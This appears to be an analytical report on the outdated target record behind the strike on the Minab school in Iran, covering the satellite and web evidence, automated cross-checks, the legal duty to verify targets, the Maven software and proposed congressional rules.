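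Automated comparison of satellite images detects physical change but does not explain it. Reuters used this method after the Minab strike and found that the school and the neighbouring compound were the only places hit within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March. The same analysis also flagged the town cemetery, where people had dug rows of graves for the children, because the software detects changes in the ground whatever their cause. A comparison of images from 2013 and 2016 would likewise have flagged new walls at the naval base, and an analyst would then have had to ask why a navy would wall off one of its own buildings and open it to the street.

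People who know the place can answer that question directly. Tenet said that officials in the CIA and the Defense Department who knew where the Chinese embassy was should have been consulted. American planners had no colleagues who had recently visited the site in Iran. Asking a resident about one building could have endangered the resident or revealed the plan. It would have been safer to ask emigrants to label every building they recognised in a picture of the whole town.

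A second official database helps if it holds different information. In Belgrade, the databases repeated one another. For Minab, the United States could also have asked Israel, but two Israeli officials said nobody had checked the target with Israel's military beforehand, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). It is not known whether Israel had its own record of the building. Any such record might have shared an origin with the American one, because much of the joint target list came from Israeli intelligence.

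A way to halt approval requires few resources, but it works only if someone has a doubt. It also has to apply to the record as well as to the strike. The analyst noticed the change at Minab about seven years before anyone approved an attack, and so could not have used a procedure that began only at approval. A hold placed on the entry at that time would still have been in effect in 2026.

### What anyone could see at Minab

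The public evidence about the school came from satellites, the school itself and a business directory. In 2013, roads led from other parts of the naval base to the building, according to the New York Times analysis that TribLive reprinted. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) compares images from 20 October 2013 and 28 October 2016. The later image shows new walls separating two buildings in the northeast corner from the rest of the compound.

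Other organisations narrowed the dates. Reuters found the wall in images from mid-2015, and the Washington Post dated the separate entrances to some time between then and early 2016.

The walls showed that the building was now separate from the base, but not what it was for. Later images gave clues to its use. The Post found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. Amnesty noted that the paint on the grounds and walls in 2017 and 2018 resembled that of other schools in the area, a comparison that any analyst with the images could have made. Erfan, summarising Bloomberg's investigation, lists a football pitch, playground markings and rows for school assemblies in an image from 2018.

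Recent images existed too. On 1 December 2025, a satellite operated by the company Vantor photographed people in front of the building, and the grounds and walls appeared to have been painted since September 2024. Human Rights Watch (2026) published another Vantor image of the compound from 19 February 2026, nine days before the strike. Amnesty saw no damage in an image taken at 10.23 on the morning of the attack.

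Reuters found an archived copy of the school's website from 2025, with photographs of girls in matching pink and white clothes in class and at play. The school's address was on Resalat Boulevard, in Alley No. 9, "behind Asef Brigade". The Asef Brigade is a missile unit of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, so a search for the unit might have led to the school. A local business listing included a photograph of the alley with a sign reading "Girls School".

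The website showed that pupils used the school but gave only an approximate location, while the satellite images showed exactly which building had a playground. A suspicious reviewer might have taken the playground for a recreation area for sailors' families, or wondered which building was "behind" the brigade, but the two sources together would have been much harder to explain away. After the strike, Reuters matched the website's photographs of the yard with verified videos from the ruins.

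The website could also have shown that other schools might be at risk. The school was one of 59 in a network affiliated with the Guard, and several listed addresses in or beside places the Guard controlled. A reviewer could have checked those addresses against the target list to look for the same mistake elsewhere, before anyone suspected the Minab building.

Shiva Amelirad, who represents Iranian teachers' unions abroad, told Amnesty that the building had been the compound's command headquarters before it became a school. If so, the old label had once described an important target, which would help explain why the building was on a list. Amnesty could not establish when the building became a school.

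A clinic in the same compound would have been harder to identify than the school. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) found that walls had gone up around the clinic between 2022 and 2023, and that the attack also hit it. Comparing images would have revealed the walls, but a clinic has no playground and may look from above like any other building on a base. Amnesty identified it as the Shahid Absalan Specialist Clinic, run by the Guard navy's health command. A reviewer would probably have needed a name on a map, a sign or a local informant to learn that it was a clinic.

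### Tracing a source to its first observation

A public map may copy its labels from an official one. If a commercial publisher had copied the 1997 American map of Belgrade, the copy would have appeared to confirm the old embassy address.

News coverage of Minab gives an example. In July, CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings, and Common Dreams, The New Arab and Harici retold the story. In September, Bloomberg reported that some staff had relied too much on Maven. Erfan repeated this and named Bloomberg, while *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, credited only "American media". CCTV's article includes the same statement from Palantir, so it is almost certainly based on Bloomberg's report too. These five articles rest on two original reports, which rely mainly on anonymous officials, but a language model that summarised them might write that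 outlets in several countries had confirmed both findings.

The model could give that impression without inventing anything, just by leaving out where each article got its information. A summary of an intelligence file can mislead in the same way if six documents in the file all repeat one report.

To test whether sources are independent, a reviewer can trace each one back to the person or instrument that observed the site, and note what they observed, when, and whether the information passed through the target record under review. Sources that rely on the same observation count as one. A source that leads back to the target record adds no independent evidence, and one whose origin nobody can find should count as a possible copy. The next table applies this test to the Minab school.

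| Source | First observation | Date of observation | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's summary of the target file | The same as the file's | The same as the file's | Nothing about the site that the file lacks |
| Vantor image | A satellite | 1 December 2025 | People and painted play areas |
| School website | Photographs taken at the school | Unknown, but no later than the 2025 archive copy | Pupils in class and at play |
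| Business listing | A photograph of the alley | Not public | A sign reading "Girls School" |

An archive date shows when somebody saved a web page, but the photographs on it may be years older. The business listing and the website may also share an origin, since schools often submit their own details to directories. The satellite image has neither problem. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch both used Vantor images, but a satellite took them on different days, so they are separate observations. Their common supplier would matter only if it had attached the wrong location to both, the kind of error that led to the faulty chart of Tubbataha Reef.

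Intelligence agencies often hide who supplied a report, which makes tracing harder. They could still number each original observation and include that number in every later document that uses it. A reviewer could then see that six documents relied on the same observation without learning the informant's name.

### False alarms

Every useful check will also flag some correct records. In the invented list of 1,000 targets, 10 records are wrong. If a program that searches public maps and websites catches 90 percent of the wrong records and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the other 990, it will flag 9 wrong records and about 49 correct ones. Only about 15 percent of its flags will be real errors.

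The program has narrowed the search considerably, even though most of its alarms are false. About one in six or seven of the flagged targets is wrong, compared with one in 100 on the original list. Only one wrong record remains among the other 940 or so.

If an analyst needs two hours to resolve each flag, the 58 flags take 116 hours, or one working day for about 15 people. Commanders could attack the unflagged targets in the meantime. If they had no analysts to spare and dropped every flagged target, they would give up about 5 percent of their legitimate targets.

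The bigger danger is that analysts get used to false alarms. Someone who has investigated dozens of flags and found nothing may begin to clear them without looking. If analysts cleared half the flags this way, they would let through an average of four or five of the nine errors the program had found.

A second check could reduce the number of flags before a person sees them. If it worked as well as the first program and their mistakes were unrelated, about 11 flags would remain, 8 of them real. But one more error would be missed, and the mistakes might well be related. For example, a real school next to a real base could cause mistakes in both a map search and an image check, because the school's listing might be slightly misplaced and its playground would appear in the picture.

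The same program's flags would be correct much more often on an older list. The earlier calculation gave 94 wrong records for a database that staff refresh every ten years. On that database, the program would raise about 130 flags, and 65 percent of them would identify real errors. This is a good reason to run such checks on the oldest entries first.

### Time, access and deception

Checking the imagery for a target list is clearly feasible in peacetime, because reviewers need only the images of the targets. Reviewing all imagery would take far longer. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At ten minutes each, 1,000 target sites would take 167 hours, or one day's work for 21 people. Ten minutes is a guess, and difficult sites would take longer.

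In wartime the same analysts have other work. The Post's sources said the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the Defense Intelligence Agency's analysts at Central Command. By March, the United States was sending in more analysts. The additional analysts were probably needed for sites whose use changed during the war, but most of the evidence at Minab had been available for years.

Outside organisations have less access to imagery than governments do. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that the company Planet delayed its images of the region by two weeks, then in April began withholding them indefinitely at the US government's request. Vantor also limited access but denied that the government had asked it to. Planet wanted to stop adversaries from using the images for tactical advantage. This concern is reasonable,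 since a recent image could show Iran which of its missiles had survived an attack.

The restrictions also make it harder for journalists and aid groups to notice a mistake or warn of one. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said a delay mainly affected how certain his team could be in a short time. A two-week delay would hardly have affected a check of the Minab school, whose play area had been visible for about nine years. It would matter far more for a school that had become a shelter the previous week.

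The risk of deception is a serious objection to relying on public information. In March, Hegseth said that Iran was firing missiles from schools and hospitals. When the Post asked for comment, his office only referred the newspaper back to his remarks. Still, if an enemy knew that a school's name on an online map could delay an attack, it would have a motive to add false ones. It could also paint a playground on the roof of a missile store.

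A reviewer can allow for possible deception by asking what it would have required. Anyone can add a label to some online maps in a few minutes. To fake the Minab evidence, Iran would have had to build walls in about 2015, paint play areas by 2017, maintain them for years, and publish matching photographs of pupils. This was possible in principle, but would have been an expensive way to protect one building. Evidence that long predates any reason to fake it deserves more trust than a recent label.

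The school's ties to the Guard might also have made a reviewer suspicious. Those ties would have been a good reason to look for military activity in the building, but not evidence that there was any.

### Automated cross-checks after Minab

Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending any anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder, which summarises the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon later announced an initiative on AI agents that The Decoder describes as a move in this direction. Such a check is well suited to the error at Minab. It would have helped less in Belgrade, where published maps disagreed, and not at all in Kunduz, where the military already had the correct location.

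Palantir's additions to Maven are harder to assess. Re-examining the intelligence behind a target could reveal an old date or two documents that contradict each other. But if the software uses only the intelligence already in the file, a file that is consistently out of date will pass. The Yeshiva World's account of the changes mentions the use of more public information, which would make the check at least partly independent. How much Maven searches outside the file is not public.

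Palantir's product brochure *Target Workbench* already advertises alerts about the "decay time of intelligence" and connections to no-strike lists, but Central Command may not have had these features switched on in February. The New Arab does not name the platform whose alerts commanders reportedly bypassed.

In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's focus on civilian protection as an attempt to prepare for a divided Washington. The commercial motive does not make the functions worse, and it may lead Palantir to fund better ones. A buyer should still ask how many outdated records the functions catch and how many correct records they wrongly flag. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published those figures.

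Testers could measure in peacetime how often the software detects that a site is no longer military. Many former bases in allied countries are now schools, offices or housing, and the date each one changed is easy to establish. They could give the software only the old military descriptions of these sites, mixed with those of a much larger number of bases still in use, and count how many of the changes it found. The results would probably be too optimistic for Iran, where there may be less public information and more deliberate deception.

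### Who decides when sources disagree

When a check raises a doubt, someone still has to resolve it. Military experts told Semafor that the Minab site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. That is probably true, but a reviewer would first have had to weigh a file that listed the site as a "naval facility" against some images that suggested otherwise.

Reviewers should not automatically trust the newest document, because an analyst may have renewed it without new evidence. They should compare the dates of the observations, and give a photograph of pupils in a classroom more weight than a guess based on the shape of a roof. They should also look for an explanation that fits all the evidence. A naval headquarters that became a school after 2013 accounts for both the old label and the playground. If the building were still a headquarters, the sign, the website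 and the painted walls would need another explanation. The captain of the USS Guardian did not look for an explanation that fit all the evidence when his two charts disagreed.

The person who resolves conflicting information about a target should not be the one who proposed the target or who needs the list finished on time. In 1999 the officers in Naples interpreted the caller's doubt in a way that let the strike continue. At Minab, senior commanders reportedly had the warnings and the authority to proceed despite them. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had in recent years used teams to advise on the civilian environment. Such a team would be well suited to review conflicting information if it had enough staff and the power to delay a strike.

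Someone also has to be responsible for keeping the record up to date. One person familiar with the process told the Post that either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency was probably responsible for updating the Minab entry. If someone who knows the process cannot say which, an analyst who doubts an entry may not know whom to tell.

If any analyst could halt any strike, a mistaken or obstinate person could hold up an entire campaign. A narrower rule would require the analyst to give a specific reason, such as "new walls and a playground in an image from 2018". The target would then stay off the list until a named officer answered with evidence from outside the record. Both the 1999 caller and the 2019 analyst could have met that standard. A general complaint that the list was old would not stop 1,000 strikes, but the oldest entries should then be checked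 first.

A hold of this kind suits fixed buildings. When troops are under fire, as the headquarters staff believed they were at Kunduz, analysts have no time to discuss a doubt, so automatically comparing the aimpoint with the no-strike list is more realistic.

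## What law and military procedure require attackers to verify

Several easy checks would probably have exposed the error at Minab, but they were not necessarily required. The main international rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also take "constant care" to spare civilians, from planning through the strike.

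The United States has not joined the treaty, but it is still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as obligatory. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the duty to verify as part of that law, and Human Rights Watch applies the same rule. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also includes a duty to take precautions. The argument over Minab is therefore mostly about how much checking the duty requires.

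### What "feasible" means for an old record

What is feasible depends on time, resources and conditions. At Kunduz, headquarters had about a minute between the crew's last message and the first shot. The building at Minab had been in American files for years. Just Security argues that the standard requires, at least, that target data be reasonably current. It finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with this, because the building could not move and its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images.

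Neither Article 57 nor the analysis sets a maximum age for records. A fixed limit would be crude because some kinds of site change use much faster than others.

Commanders reportedly knew before the war that much of their intelligence was old, which makes skipping checks on it harder to defend. Lack of time is only a partial excuse, because the United States had some control over when the war began, although delay could have lost it the element of surprise.

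The treaty also defines a military target by its use "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so the building's past as a naval facility did not make it a lawful target in 2026. When in doubt, attackers must presume that a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, is civilian. According to Just Security, the Law of War Manual also includes a presumption that schools are civilian. But such a presumption helps only if someone has a doubt, and a reviewer whose file describes a naval facility has no reason to suspect that the building is a school.

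### An honest mistake or a failure to look

The more lenient reading of Minab relies on a qualification the United States adds to the law. Under it, an attack is acceptable if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful, because commanders can act only on the information they have. This is a strong defense of the people at the end of the process, such as a ship's crew with a set of coordinates or a lawyer with a complete file on a naval base, who could have made an honest mistake.

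Sarah Yager, Washington director at Human Rights Watch, said the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", even if nobody meant to hit a school. Just Security likewise treats failing to take reasonable steps to verify a target as a violation in itself, separate from that of hitting a civilian building. On this reading, investigators should examine both what the file contained and what a short search would have added to it.

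The two readings are closer than they look, because the American standard also requires the belief to be reasonable. A belief is hard to call reasonable when it rests on an old entry for a fixed site and nobody had properly examined the recent images, even though they were available. The second reading fits the public evidence better, especially if the reports of bypassed warnings are accurate.

A violation by a state does not automatically make anyone a criminal. Just Security argues that a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence would not be enough. The United States has not joined that treaty. Human Rights Watch counts reckless violations as war crimes, as well as deliberate ones. The difference matters at Minab because approving targets despite warnings looks much more like recklessness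 than intent.

Commanders can also be responsible for crimes they knew about or consciously ignored. According to Just Security, this rule was unlikely to apply without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the wrong classification. The warnings that CNN later reported would probably not be specific enough, unless one was attached to the school's entry.

Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law the more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to carry it out. They would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. Even this charge could be difficult to prove, because it is unclear who was responsible for updating the school's entry. It also applies only to service members, so it would not cover a civilian analyst.

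### Whether US procedure requires independent evidence

Joint Publication 3-60, the US military's main manual on targeting, comes closest to requiring attackers to check a target against evidence independent of its record. According to Just Security, the manual requires staff to confirm a target's current status and to review "all-source intelligence" instead of accepting an inherited database label. All-source intelligence draws on different kinds of material, such as images, intercepted signals and reports from people, but none of it has to be independent of the target record.

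Target vetting, which is optional, could bring in other agencies' evidence. The command has to make sure that its information is up to date, but apparently does not have to ask another agency to check it.

According to an analysis in Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency shares responsibility for checking a target with Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander. Military lawyers take part at every level of command, but the analysis concludes that a legal review based on the agency's old classification would not have revealed the error. Giving several people the same responsibility may encourage each to assume that another has done the checking, as happened before the Belgrade strike.

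### Whether the weapons directive covers Maven

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes it as focused on how people select and engage targets with an autonomous weapon. The Maven Smart System recommends targets to people, who then order attacks with ordinary weapons, so the directive probably does not cover it in that role.

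A proposal in the House of Representatives supports this interpretation. It would require the Pentagon to write rules for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software for developing targets and choosing weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, told the magazine that this would be a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not already cover such software.

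Clark also argued that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas an AI system's reasoning is hard to inspect. He is right that the AI's reasoning is harder to inspect, but the planners' different expertise did not help in 1999, when they all relied on the same coordinates.

The gap in the directive affects many targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to work in Maven. According to the statement, this work helped send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. The statement does not show that Grok had any part in choosing the school.

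### The civilian-harm programme and its cuts

During President Trump's first term, Congress told the Pentagon to do more to prevent civilian casualties. In 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which built on work under three of his predecessors (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*).

Bowman and colleagues report that its staff worked with commanders on target planning and checked that targets were military. The staff helped compile no-strike lists, which included schools and religious and cultural sites. They also told planners where many civilians were present and suggested smaller or more precise weapons. This work could have brought in outside evidence about a building, but staff who looked only at the existing no-strike list would have found nothing about the school.

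The plan was a policy, which is easier to abandon than a law. The panel *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements* considered the criticism that such policies might become legal obligations and the opposite criticism that they were empty words. Events after 2024 fit the second better. According to Just Security, the policies remained intact on paper while the resources for them shrank drastically. This may explain why some accounts say the Trump administration ended the programme and others say it still exists.

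There is good evidence that the cuts were large, but the exact percentage is less certain. Bowman and colleagues report that Hegseth cut the teams by 90 percent, though they do not name a source for the figure. A US official told them that Central Command had only one person left on this work and that commands were paying for analysts out of their own budgets. Central Command's team reportedly fell from ten people to one, which is also a 90 percent cut, so the two accounts may describe the same reduction.

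Nobody has shown that the cuts caused the strike. That would require evidence that the larger team would have examined this building, found the school and persuaded a commander to remove it from the target list. The outdated entry also went uncorrected for more than two years between Austin's signing of the plan and the start of the cuts. But planners reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, when a full team would have been most useful. The cuts probably made it less likely that anyone would catch the error, but how much less is unknown.

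### What Congress has asked for

Much of the congressional response has been about getting the facts. In his letter of 24 July, Kaine asked Hegseth seven questions and requested answers by 14 August. Four concern the unpublished report, including who still has to sign it. The others are about how analysts report concerns about a target, how the military then reviews it, and why the school stayed on the list for years. A good answer would show whether the analyst in 2019 failed to use an existing procedure or had none. Human Rights Watch had already called in March for a hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants, including AI's role.

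The annual defence authorisation bill could change these rules. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing it with a Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The two chambers normally negotiate a compromise and vote on it in December or January. There is no sign that a final bill had become law by early December 2026.

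The *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027*, from the committee's Democrats, says the bill, as it left committee, required a report on the Minab investigation. Section 1524 of the House bill would extend Directive 3000.09. According to Just Security, the new policy would have to cover human responsibility, testing, training and the ability to trace how a system was used. Tracing could help a great deal if it included the origin and date of each target label.

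The Senate committee's version is more detailed. Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, and requires that commanders and operators have "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They must be able to supervise the system, intervene, stop it and understand the context in which it operates. Staff would also learn to question and override its output. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force.

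Both versions would have the Pentagon record failures of AI systems, but Minab might not qualify, because a program that correctly displays an outdated label has arguably not malfunctioned. To cover such cases, the Pentagon would have to record errors in the data as well as the software.

Some of the separate Senate bills have a similar weakness. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require a person to review uncertain or anomalous AI outputs, but a label that matches every document in the file would not look anomalous. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban certain autonomous weapons and allow exceptions only for those with an error rate no higher than that of trained people. If a test gave the weapon and the people the same outdated records, both could make the same mistakes, and the weapon would meet that condition.

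Just Security criticises the bills for focusing on the final decision to use force and giving less attention to how AI helps develop targets beforehand. None of the provisions it describes sets a maximum age for target data or requires evidence from outside the target record.

### Which requirements a circular check would satisfy

The table considers a reviewer who compares a proposed target only with the record it came from.

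| Requirement | Would a circular check satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Article 57 duty to verify | No, if better evidence was easy to obtain |
| US good-faith standard | Only if it was reasonable to rely on the record |
| Joint Publication 3-60 | No, as Just Security reads it, though documents that repeat the record might pass as several sources |
| Target vetting | Possibly, if the agencies rely on the same old reporting; commanders may also skip vetting |
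| Legal review | Yes, if the lawyer accepts the file's description of the site |
| Directive 3000.09 | It probably does not apply to software that only recommends targets |
| Senate bill, section 1647 | Probably, if the reviewer has the training and authority to stop the strike |
| House bill, section 1524 | Unknown until the Pentagon writes the new policy |

Outside lawyers usually apply Article 57 after a strike, using evidence the military's reviewers never examined. Before the strike, staff follow the military's own procedures. Even if they complete every review correctly, the attack could still breach the duty to verify.
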